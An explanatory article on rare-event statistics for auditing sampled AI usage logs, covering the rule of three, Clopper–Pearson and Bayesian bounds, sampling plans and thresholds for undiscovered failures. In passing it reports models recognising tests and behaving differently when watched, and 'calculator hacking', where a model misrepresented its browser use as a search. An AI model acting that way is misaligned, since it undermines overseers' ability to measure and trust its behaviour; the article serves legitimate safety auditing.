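# Rare-event statistics for auditing sampled AI usage logs

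## What a sample of usage logs can show about a known failure

A usage-log audit reviews records of what users typed and what a deployed AI system answered, to learn how often the system does something it should not. A large service produces far more records than anyone can read, so auditors read a sample, which often contains no case of the most serious kinds of behaviour. Rare-event statistics deals with such results. Medicine has long needed it for complications that no patient has suffered so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a complication rate of zero in a finite group of patients still leaves room for a real risk, and that a simple formula gives the upper limit of that risk. The same formula can be used to limit how common a behaviour could be when a sample of logs contains no case of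 it.

The need for an audit often arises from red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to see how it can fail. If a red team gets a chatbot to tell a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor, the company knows that this failure is possible. It still has to find out how often the failure happens to real users, because one that reaches ten people a month may call for a different response than one that reaches fifty thousand.

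### Why the red team's success rate does not answer the question

Red teams often report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate estimates the chance of success for one particular mix of attack goals, under one set of conditions, with one rule for what counts as a success. If any of these changes, the rate estimates a different quantity.

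Counting a prompt as a success when any of several answers is bad can greatly raise the success rate. If a prompt produces a bad answer 1% of the time, the chance of at least one bad answer in 392 is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or about 98%. The 392 comes from a published comparison of two jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards), in which one method had 392 answers per prompt and the other had one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, respectively. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers to each of 160 plain prompts from a small Llama 2 chat model, at a setting that makes answers more random, and reached a success rate of 83% without a jailbreak. Some real users do try again after a refusal, but an attack success rate does not show how many.

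The choice of prompts distorts the measured failure rate even when each prompt gets a single answer. Testers pick prompts that they expect to trigger the failure, while ordinary users mostly ask about other things. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI to compare the two kinds of rate for one model, GPT-5.4. The "challenging prompts" in the table are real user prompts that had drawn bad answers from earlier models. The last column is the ratio of the two rates.

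| Category of failure | Bad answers to challenging prompts | Bad answers per 100,000 in real traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | none |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | none |

No single conversion factor turns the first column of figures into the second. Sexual content has a much lower rate than harassment or violence on the challenging prompts and the highest rate of the five in real traffic. For extremism and non-violent wrongdoing the challenging prompts produced no bad answers, yet both failures occurred in use. (An automatic grader labelled the real traffic, so those figures carry whatever mistakes it made.)

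Williams and colleagues tried something close to using a separate factor for each category. For each category, they fitted a curve linking the two rates in three earlier models, then used it to predict the result for GPT-5.4. The prediction for violence was good, at 12.1 per 100,000 against an actual 13.7, but the prediction for non-violent wrongdoing was 0.7 against 11.4, too low by a factor of 16. The challenging prompts were not much better at showing the direction of change. Across three successive model releases, they correctly indicated whether a failure would become more or less common in 16 of 27 cases. A company that relied on these prompts would have little way of knowing which of its estimates were about right.

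OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. OpenAI selected these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it gives the same warning that error rates such as this 8% do not represent average traffic.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and tasks and asked it which came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the records from real use. This does not prove that behaviour changes, and the challenging prompts in the table came from real traffic. But it is one more reason to doubt that a rate measured on artificial tests carries over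 to real use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish two reasons that tests can mislead about deployment: the mix of queries can differ, and tests use far fewer queries. A test set usually holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so a rare failure can be absent from the test and still occur in use even if the mix is identical. Random sampling from the logs removes the first problem for the traffic that the logs cover. It only reduces the second, because a sample can still miss a rare failure, and most of the statistics of log audits deals with that possibility.

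Red-teaming is still useful. Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as a kind of "existence proof", which produces examples and exposes problems nobody had thought to look for. An audit of a known failure depends on that work, since the auditors have to know what to look for.

### What the audit counts

A *failure* is an instance in the logs of the specific bad behaviour that the audit is looking for, as defined by the auditors before they read any logs. For the chatbot's advice on medicines, they need to decide beforehand whether the advice counts if the user asked for dialogue in a novel, or if the chatbot corrected itself two messages later. Reviewers who settle such questions case by case, after seeing the logs, can reduce a small count to zero without intending to be dishonest.

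*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives a good example of a question that specifies in advance the behaviour, what to count, the population and the period: among conversations in which users in the United States seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many per calendar year does an AI system encourage them or fail to discourage them?

An audit counts *units*, which can be messages, conversations or users. The *failure rate*, written *p*, is the share of all logged units that contain a failure. The same events give different rates in different units. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of the users active in a given week but in only 0.01% of messages. (These are signs of distress in users, not failures of the model, but the arithmetic is the same.) If 10,000 users each send 100 messages a week,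 then 7 users show such signs, and the signs appear in 100 of the 1,000,000 messages, or about 14 messages for each affected user. The rate per user is seven times the rate per message because one message is enough to count a user as affected, while the user's ordinary messages add to the total number of messages and so lower the rate per message.

Both figures are correct. A rate per user measures the share of users who encountered the problem, and a rate per message measures how often the system's answers go wrong. A rate per user also needs a stated time period, since more users will encounter a given failure at least once over a year than over a week.

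A failure rate over all logged units can make a result look stronger than it is, because many of those units gave the system no occasion to fail. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, the company that employs most of the research team. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations, without seeing the automatic screening results, and looked for cases in which a user showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and received no crisis resources, such as a hotline number. They found none, but only 6 of the 600 conversations contained such signs. Zero failures in 600 is the correct basis for a failure rate over all conversations, while the evidence on how well the chatbot treats users at risk is six successes in six conversations.

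### Why the sample has to be random

The *sampling frame* is the set of logs from which the auditors can draw, and it may not include all traffic. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling* gives the example of a survey that picks households from a list of telephone numbers and so leaves out every household without a telephone. In the Ash audit, the frame held only conversations of users who had agreed to share their data for research, and those users may differ from the rest. A sample can represent its frame, but even a larger sample can't show whether the frame represents the whole service.

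In *simple random sampling*, every unit in the frame has the same chance of selection. Because these chances are known, auditors can calculate how much a sample is likely to differ from the frame. Statistics Canada's *Sample design* states the general requirement that every unit have a known chance of selection greater than zero. Neither a folder of user complaints nor a list of conversations that looked suspicious to an engineer meets this requirement. Both may contain many failures, but nobody knows what chance an ordinary failure had of being included.

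The calculations also assume *independence*, meaning that whether one sampled unit contains a failure does not change the chance that the next one does. Randomly drawing single conversations from a very large frame is close enough to independent, even if a few users account for most of the failures. If the auditors draw users and read all of each user's conversations, the assumption fails because one user's conversations tend to resemble each other.

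### An audit that finds nothing

Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a month. Auditors draw a simple random sample of 100,000 conversations from the complete logs, and reviewers read every one, looking for advice to stop a prescribed medicine. We assume for now that the reviewers make no mistakes. They find no conversation that contains this advice.

A sample of 100,000 sounds large, and it is natural to conclude that the problem hardly exists. Suppose, though, that the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. The service then produces 1,000 failures a month. A randomly drawn conversation is free of failure with probability 0.99999, and because the draws are independent, the chance that all 100,000 are free of failure is

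(1 − 1/100,000)<sup>100,000</sup> ≈ e<sup>−1</sup> ≈ 0.37.

If a failure occurs at a small rate *p*, the chance that a sample of *n* conversations contains no failures is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>, where *np* is the average number of failures in a sample of that size. When *np* is 1, about 37% of audits would find nothing, even if 1,000 conversations a month went wrong.

| True failure rate | Failures a month | Average number in the sample | Chance of finding none |
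|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 2 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 5% |

In the Ash audit, the random sample of 600 conversations did not include at least three failures from the set of 20,000 it was drawn from. An automatic judge had screened the larger set, and clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the product's own safety classifier had missed. They found three conversations about self-harm in which the user had received no crisis resources. The sample was likely to miss them, because a random draw of 600 from 20,000 misses all three about 91% of the time.

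An audit that finds no failures is still evidence against high failure rates. If the invented service had a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the sample would contain ten failures on average, and only about one audit in 22,000 would find none. Auditors express this evidence as an *upper bound*, calculated from the sample by a method that gives a value below the true failure rate in at most a stated share of audits. If that share is 5%, the *confidence level* is 95%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound for the invented audit at about 3 in 100,000. This is plausible because, as the table shows, only one audit in twenty would find no failures at that rate. At 95% confidence, the auditors can report "no more than about 3,000 failures" a month, even though they found none in the sample.

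The confidence level describes how the procedure performs over many audits. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this service's rate lies below the bound. That claim would also need an assumption about which rates were likely before anyone read a log.

When a medical study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. Auditors of usage logs have to answer similar questions and some further ones. They must first establish what upper bound on the failure rate a sample with no failures supports, then how many logs they would need to lower that bound, and whether drawing more heavily from risky conversations can reduce that number without biasing the result. They must also ask how reliable the reviewers are, since reviewers may overlook failures in the logs they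 read, and which users, traffic and months the result applies to.

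## Bounding the failure rate when the sample contains none

The rule of three comes from asking which failure rate would give a clean sample, one without failures, in only one audit in twenty.

### Deriving the rule of three

If the failure rate is *p*, a sample of *n* independently drawn units is clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This probability falls as *p* rises. The bound is the rate at which it reaches 5%:

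(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking the *n*th root of both sides and rearranging gives the exact 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

Taking natural logarithms instead gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three.

| Units reviewed, none with a failure | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
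|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 2.996 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |

The approximation is always slightly too high, so it never makes a service look safer than the exact formula would. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for samples of more than 30, and log audits usually use far larger ones. For the invented audit, the exact formula lowers the bound of about 3,000 conversations a month by only about four.

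Auditors who want more than 95% confidence replace 0.05 with a smaller number. The numerator becomes 4.61 at 99% and 5.30 at 99.5%, which raises the bound for the invented audit to about 4,610 and 5,300 conversations, respectively. Going from 95% to 99.5% makes wrong bounds ten times rarer but raises the bound by only 77%.

That trade is useful when one audit covers many kinds of failure. With twenty separate 95% bounds, at least one could easily be too low. To keep the chance of that to at most 5%, the auditors can set each bound's error chance at 0.25%, which requires a numerator of about 6.

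The rule is older than its use in surgery. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, cite a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, which presented the rule to doctors. Eypasch and colleagues later applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on how many operations each series contained. A high bound from a small series reflects limited evidence and does not show that its surgeons were more dangerous.

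### When the sample contains a few failures

Suppose the reviewers had found one conversation with the dangerous advice. The *Clopper–Pearson method* extends the same reasoning to this case. It finds the rate at which a sample would contain the observed number of failures *or fewer* only 5% of the time. For one failure, the equation adds the chance of finding none to the chance of finding exactly one:

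(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> = 0.05.

With no failures, only the first term remains, which gives the exact bound derived above. In large samples, the solution is again a fixed number divided by *n*.

| Failures in the sample of 100,000 | Simple estimate per month | Numerator | 95% upper bound per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.74 | 4,740 |
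| 2 | 2,000 | 6.30 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 7.75 | 7,750 |

One failure raises the bound by a little over half. An audit that finds one therefore supports a claim not much weaker than a clean audit does, and auditors have no good reason to explain the failure away. It also rules out extremely low rates. Cook, in *First time seeing a rare event*, gives an interval from about 0.1/*n* to 4.7/*n* after one event in *n* observations. (His upper end resembles the 4.74 above by coincidence, since he uses a two-sided interval and a Bayesian method.)

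The confidence interval formula in most introductory textbooks does not work when the sample contains no failures. It adds and subtracts a margin of 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*) from the observed rate *r*, assuming that sample results follow a normal distribution. If *r* is zero, the margin is also zero, and the interval runs from zero to zero. This happens because the formula estimates sampling error from the variation within the sample, and a sample without failures has no variation.

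The normal approximation is also misleading when a sample of 100,000 contains one failure. Its one-sided version, which uses 1.645 in place of 1.96, gives an upper limit of 2.64 in 100,000. This is lower than the limit of 3 in 100,000 for a sample with no failures, so finding a failure would appear to make the service safer. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out that the common approximate methods cannot be applied when a clinical study has no adverse events, and that such studies often report no interval at all.

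### What "95% confident" means

The bound is too low in at most 5% of audits, and the exact share depends on the true rate. If the true rate is 2 in 100,000, the bound is never too low, because the lowest bound an audit of this size can produce is about 3 in 100,000. If the true rate is 4 in 100,000, the bound is too low only when the sample contains no failures, which happens in 1.8% of audits. The share comes close to 5% only at particular true rates, such as just above 3 in 100,000.

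The 5% error rate applies across all audits, including those that find failures. For a service with a true rate of 4 in 100,000, every audit that finds no failures reports a bound that is too low. Such audits are rare, but a company that publishes only its clean audits cannot claim that 95% of its published bounds are correct.

The rule of three bounds the average number of failures in samples of the same size, and any one sample can contain more than the average. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, therefore criticise writers who treat three as a reasonable maximum for a second sample of that size.

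Suppose the rate stays the same and two equally large samples contain four failures between them. Each failure was equally likely to fall in either sample, so the chance that all four fell in the second is (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25%. For five failures the chance is 3.1%. At the 5% level, an unchanged rate is therefore compatible with up to four failures after a clean first sample, but not with five. Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for the next sample. If the invented audit finds three failures next month, that alone is weak evidence that the chatbot has got worse.

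### Bayesian bounds

Auditors can use Bayesian statistics to say that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below some value. They must first specify a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible they considered each possible rate before reading any logs. Combining the prior with the sample gives the *posterior distribution*, and the 95% Bayesian bound is the rate with 95% of the posterior probability below it.

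Statisticians often choose a beta prior, written Beta(*a*, *b*), for a failure rate. This prior carries about as much information as an earlier sample of *a* + *b* units with *a* failures. After *n* further units without a failure, the posterior is Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

The *uniform prior*, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. It gives a bound of 1 − 0.05<sup>1/(*n*+1)</sup>, or about 3/(*n* + 1). Jovanovic and Levy published this Bayesian version of the rule of three in 1997. For the invented audit, this bound is almost identical to 3/*n*, so anyone who accepts the uniform prior can also say that the rate is below 3 in 100,000 with 95% probability.

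Other priors that statisticians call "noninformative" give different answers. The *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(1/2, 1/2), puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3). He calls it neutral because, once a sample contains at least one failure, the true rate is about as likely to be above the observed rate as below it. The table applies all three priors to the invented audit. The last column gives the posterior median, which the true figure is equally likely to be above or below.

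| Prior | 95% bound | Bound per month | Median per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 3.00/*n* | 3,000 | about 690 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 1.92/*n* | 1,920 | about 230 |
| Neutral, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 1.47/*n* | 1,470 | about 100 |

Reading more clean logs does not remove the disagreement, because all three bounds shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. The uniform bound stays about twice the neutral one. As *a* approaches zero, so does the bound.

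The Jeffreys bound also lacks the rule of three's guarantee. If the true rate were 2 in 100,000, about 14% of audits would find no failures and report a bound of 1.92 in 100,000, which is below the true rate. Kerman replies that average performance over many studies matters more to most practitioners than performance at the least favourable rate. If the true rates vary across studies as the prior describes, 95% of the Bayesian bounds are correct. He also considers the uniform prior unrealistic for clinical trials because it puts so much weight on rates near one half.

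Statisticians have not settled whether classical or Bayesian methods are better for zero counts. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable classical treatment of zero counts in physics and turned to Bayesian methods. Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior, partly because it agrees with the rule of three. The rule of three has a practical advantage for safety claims addressed to outsiders because its error limit holds whatever the true failure rate is, so readers do not have to accept the company's view of which rates were plausible.

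### The case for informative priors

Winkler and colleagues object to all noninformative priors. These priors give such different results when there are no events that choosing one does not make an analysis objective. They are also implausible. Every symmetric prior gives a 50% probability to rates above one half, which for the invented service would mean an even chance that the chatbot tells users to stop their medicines in most of its conversations. Winkler and colleagues recommend an *informative prior*, which represents what people know before they see the data.

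Their first example, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a contrast agent, a substance doctors give patients before some medical scans. An old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on its risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. Suppose that before the study an expert expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was less than five times as high. Winkler and colleagues turn these beliefs into the prior Beta(0.042, 27.96). After the 167 patients, the 95% upper bound is 0.11% and the posterior mean is 0.022%.

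Their second argument is that an upper bound makes a bad estimate. A screening programme had tested about 13,000 newborns for certain rare metabolic disorders with no positive results. Then Casey, the daughter of one of the researchers, tested positive. How likely she was to be ill depended on how often healthy children test positive.

About 1 newborn in 250,000 has the disorder, and the test detects nearly every case. If the false positive rate equals its upper bound, 3 in 13,000, then 250,000 newborns produce about 58 false positives and one true one, and Casey's chance of being ill is about 2%. If the rate is zero, as observed, she is certainly ill. Winkler and colleagues consulted medical experts, chose the prior Beta(1, 999) and arrived at an average false positive rate of 1 in 14,000. At that rate, there are about 18 false positives for each true one, and Casey's chance of being ill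 is 5.3%.

The upper bound made the child's illness seem almost three times less likely than the researchers' own estimate did, even though it looked like the cautious choice. Using zero would have been a much larger mistake. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, calculate that raising the false positive rate from zero to 1 in 13,000 cuts the probability of illness from 100% to 4.9%.

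Auditors can misuse a bound in similar ways when they review logs. Suppose the invented company knows that its previous model gave the dangerous advice in 2 of every 100,000 conversations. Finding no failures is mild evidence that the new model is better, even though its bound of 3 in 100,000 is higher than the old rate. Adding bounds is also misleading. If reviewers look for ten kinds of failure in the same 100,000 conversations and find none, the ten bounds add up to 30 in 100,000. But if they define a failure as any of the ten, the rule of three limits the combined rate to 3 in 100,000.

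In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose a separate estimate for comparisons, 2/(5*n*), which they derive by minimising the largest expected error. In the invented audit, this gives about 400 failures a month. It is a reasonable rough central figure and lies between the medians for the uniform and Jeffreys priors.

A sample with no failures is weak evidence that anything has improved. In one example from Quigley and colleagues, 1% of sepsis cases nationally end in a death that faster treatment would have prevented. A hospital changes its procedures and has no such death among 50 patients. The proposed estimate is 0.8%, and Quigley and colleagues conclude that the change reduced the risk. But if the change had no effect, the hospital would have had a 61% chance of seeing no preventable death in 50 patients.

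### When the prior decides the answer

The main objection to informative priors is that a sample without failures can do little to correct them. Kerman argues that such a sample contains no evidence that the rate differs from zero, so any evidence that it does must come from the prior. He still considers an appropriate informative prior necessary for confident Bayesian statements, but he worries that people may build one badly without noticing.

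Kerman examined a prior made in much the same way as the one for the contrast agent. In an earlier study, 2 of 1,400 patients on placebo had an adverse event. The proposed prior had the same average rate and put 95% of its probability below five times that rate. Kerman found that two quite different priors meet both conditions: Beta(0.042, 29.38) and Beta(0.224, 156.4). If a further 1,400 patients have no events, the posterior mean is about 3 in 100,000 with the first prior and 14 in 100,000 with the second. An expert who had stated only those two conditions could not choose between these estimates, which differ by a factor of almost five.

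In a log audit, a strong prior can also lower the bound without reviewers reading any more logs. Jovanovic and Levy's formula gives a bound of about 3/(*n* + *b*) for a Beta(1, *b*) prior. With *b* at 100,000, the bound for the hypothetical audit falls from 3,000 conversations a month to 1,500. With *b* at 900,000, it falls to 300, but a prior that strong would need support from something like an earlier audit of 900,000 conversations.

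Even real earlier data may not apply to a new model. Williams and colleagues, for example, predicted non-violent wrongdoing poorly. Kerman advises giving an earlier study less weight than its sample size would suggest, to allow for differences between studies. A company can reasonably use an informative prior for its own decisions, but in a public report it should also give the rule-of-three bound so readers can see how much of the result comes from the logs.

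### Counting failures in a finite month of logs

All these bounds concern a rate. Auditors may instead want to know how many failures one particular month of logs contains. Let *D* be that number and *f* the fraction of the month's logs that the auditors review. A simple random sample misses any given failure with probability 1 − *f*, and it misses all *D* of them with probability close to (1 − *f*)<sup>*D*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the largest whole number *D* for which

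(1 − *f*)<sup>*D*</sup> ≥ 0.05.

| Fraction of the month's logs reviewed, no failures found | Largest compatible number of failures | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 298 | 300 |
| 10% | 28 | 30 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 |
| 100% | 0 | 3 |

Statisticians call this adjustment a *finite-population correction*. The invented audit reviews 0.1% of the month's conversations, so the correction lowers its bound by only six failures, and the auditors can ignore it. The correction matters more for a small pilot. If a pilot produces 2,000 conversations and reviewers read 1,000 of them and find no failures, the result is compatible with at most four failures, compared with six under the rule of three.

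The last row of the table shows why the auditors need to decide whether they are asking about the pilot itself or about later conversations. If they read all 2,000 pilot conversations, find no failures and overlook none, they know that the pilot had none. But the chatbot could still fail in later conversations of the same kind. For those, the whole pilot is a sample of 2,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%.

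## Choosing how many logs to review

Before drawing a sample, auditors can use the rule of three in reverse. They choose a *target*, the failure rate that the upper bound must not exceed, and calculate how many logs they need to review to meet it.

### The size of a clean sample

A clean sample of *n* logs gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, so reaching a target bound of *t* requires about 3/*t* logs, or about 4.6/*t* at 99% confidence. The exact number at 95% confidence is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *t*), rounded up.

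| Target | Clean logs needed at 95% | Clean logs needed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Suppose the invented company wants to report that its chatbot gives the dangerous advice in no more than 1,000 conversations a month. That is a rate of 1 in 100,000, so the company needs about 300,000 clean logs, three times as many as its auditors reviewed.

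The same arithmetic applies to tests before release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also gets 299 for a rate of 1% and notes that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for that. A higher rate or lower confidence requires fewer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with software agents trained by trial and error, needs only about 45 test runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

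Kaur also measures how weak a clean sample is as evidence that a fix has worked, by comparing the probability of a clean sample if the fix halved the failure rate with the probability if it changed nothing. If the old rate was 1%, a clean run of 138 prompts is twice as likely under the halved rate, and a clean run of 458 is ten times as likely. Lower old rates require longer runs to reach the same ratios. With 100,000 trials, a clean result is less than twice as likely under the halved rate if the old rate was below about 1.4 in 100,000. If the invented company's previous model failed in 2 of every 100,000 conversations, the clean audit is 2.7 times as likely under a halved rate as under an unchanged one.

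### How often a good service passes

Reviewing 3/*t* logs ensures that a service at or above the target passes at most 5% of the time, but a service below the target can still fail. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is about e<sup>−3*p*/*t*</sup>, which is only 22% when *p* is half the target.

For an 80% chance of passing, 3*p*/*t* has to be about 0.22, so the true rate must be about 13 times below the target. The invented company could have only about 74 failures a month if it wanted an 80% chance of showing that it has no more than 1,000. With 500 failures a month, it would meet its target but still fail the audit 78% of the time.

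The company can improve its chances of passing by reviewing more logs and allowing a few failures. The Clopper–Pearson numerators for small counts give sample sizes of 4.74/*t* logs with one failure allowed, 6.30/*t* with two and 7.75/*t* with three. The table applies these plans to the target of 1,000 failures a month. Under every plan, a service exactly at the target passes 5% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Logs to review | Chance of passing with 500 failures a month | With 250 a month | With 100 a month | Monthly failures at which 80% of audits pass |
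|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 47% | 74% | 74 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 67% | 92% | 174 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% | 79% | 97% | 244 |
| 3 | 775,000 | 46% | 87% | 99% | 296 |

Allowing the first extra failure helps most. It requires reviewing 58% more logs, but the company's true failure rate can be more than twice as high with the same 80% chance of passing.

Manufacturers have used such plans for decades to decide whether to accept a batch of goods, a practice known as *acceptance sampling*. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the handbook of the US standards institute, sets two requirements. A good batch must pass with high probability and a bad batch with low probability, and the two equations together fix both the sample size and the number of failures allowed. (An OC curve, or operating characteristic curve, plots the chance of passing against the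 true failure rate.)

The invented company can plan in the same way. If it believes the true figure is about 250 failures a month and wants at least an 80% chance of passing, it needs the plan that allows three failures. If the true figure is closer to 500, it has to allow 12 failures and review about 1.94 million logs. The number of logs to review rises quickly as the true rate approaches the target, because it takes a larger sample to tell two similar rates apart.

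As the table shows, a plan that allows no failures gives the same protection at the target as the plans that allow some. The main difference is that it rejects more good services. SQC Online's *About Accept-On-Zero (AOZ) Plans* also says that no-failure plans protect customers no better than other plans that meet the same criterion. A company may still prefer a no-failure plan because it sounds stricter. The same page attributes much of these plans' popularity to firms worried about lawsuits, such as car makers and drug companies, which would rather have no record of passing a batch with a known defect. The invented company has the same incentive, since a report of "two failures found, audit passed" is awkward to publish.

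Zero-failure plans also reject more batches unless quality is close to perfect, and this probably increases the total amount of inspection, according to Minitab's *How do I create an accept on none (C=0) acceptance sampling plan?* In one of NIST's examples, a factory inspects 52 items from each batch of 10,000, allows three defects and checks every item in a rejected batch. If 3% of items are defective, it inspects an average of 753 items per batch. A zero-failure plan that is about as strict towards batches with 12% defects needs a sample of only 17, but it rejects 40% of the batches with 3% defects, which raises the average to about 4,050 items. A company that fails a log audit will not reread all 100 million conversations, but it may delay a release or start an investigation, and it should take those consequences into account when it chooses a plan.

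### Searching for many kinds of failure at once

Most audits look for more than one kind of failure. Checking for twenty known kinds requires a numerator of about 6, so meeting the target of 1 in 100,000 takes 600,000 clean logs, only twice as many as for one kind.

But passing becomes much harder. If the twenty kinds are equally common, each must occur at about 1/540 of the target rate or less for the company to have at least an 80% chance of finding none of them. A zero-failure plan is therefore a poor choice for a long list of failures, even if the service is very good.

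Auditors may also want to put an upper limit on the rate of kinds of failure that nobody has described yet. Williams and colleagues tried to do this for GPT-5.4. Before looking at deployment data, they registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at or above a *detectable threshold*, which is the lowest failure rate at which a planned audit has at most a stated chance of missing the failure. If that chance is 5% and the audit looks for one known failure that reviewers always recognise, the threshold is 3/*n*.

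An automated search for unfamiliar behaviour may well miss a single odd conversation. Williams and colleagues therefore assumed that their search would always detect a new kind of failure that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They also assumed that there were at most ten new kinds.

They allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one kind of failure above the threshold and divided it equally among the ten kinds, or 0.5% each. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the *union bound*. The rule holds even if the kinds of failure tend to occur together.

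What remains is to find how common a failure must be for the sample to contain fewer than ten cases only 0.5% of the time. An average of ten per sample is far too low, since 46% of samples would then contain nine or fewer. If *λ* is the average number per sample, the condition is

e<sup>−*λ*</sup>(1 + *λ* + *λ*<sup>2</sup>/2! + … + *λ*<sup>9</sup>/9!) ≤ 0.005.

The smallest *λ* that satisfies this condition is almost exactly 20. The sample contained about 700,000 conversations, so the threshold is 20/700,000, or 2.86 in 100,000. The rule of three would give 0.43 in 100,000 for the same sample. The next table separates the two reasons for the difference.

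| Cases needed before the search notices | Kinds of failure | Average number needed in the sample | Threshold with 700,000 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.43 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.76 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 2.24 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.86 in 100,000 |

Most of the increase comes from needing ten cases. As a result, 700,000 logs give about the same threshold for unknown failures as the invented audit's 100,000 logs give for one known failure.

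The search found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic, as Williams and colleagues had predicted. The strength of this evidence depends on their two assumptions.

The limit of ten new kinds has little effect on the threshold. Raising the limit to a hundred would give each kind an error chance of 0.05%, increase the average number needed to 23.7, and put the threshold at 3.4 in 100,000. How reviewers divide failures into kinds matters more. If they split one behaviour into five narrow kinds, each kind has fewer cases and is less likely to reach ten.

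The threshold also applies to each kind separately, so it does not limit their combined rate. Suppose there were ten new kinds, each with a rate of 1 in 100,000. Each would occur seven times on average in the sample, and if their counts were independent, there would be a 16% chance that none occurred ten times or more. Together they would affect 10 in 100,000 conversations, more than three times the threshold.

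The assumption of certain detection is harder to defend. The evidence for it comes from "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The automated search, applied afterwards to simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, would have found this behaviour before that model's release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns one relatively common behaviour. Calculator hacking occurred at a rate of 35.2 in 100,000 in GPT-5.4's traffic, which would give about 246 cases in a sample of 700,000. Finding a behaviour with hundreds of cases is weak evidence that the search would detect one with ten.

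If the search needed 20 cases, the threshold would rise to 4.8 in 100,000, and if it needed 50, to 10 in 100,000. Auditors could test the assumption that ten cases are enough by planting ten examples each of various unusual failures in a set of logs, without telling whoever runs the search. This takes a lot of work. Even if the search found all of 20 planted kinds, it could still miss up to 14% of such kinds by the exact zero-count formula, far more than the 0.5% chance of error calculated for each kind.

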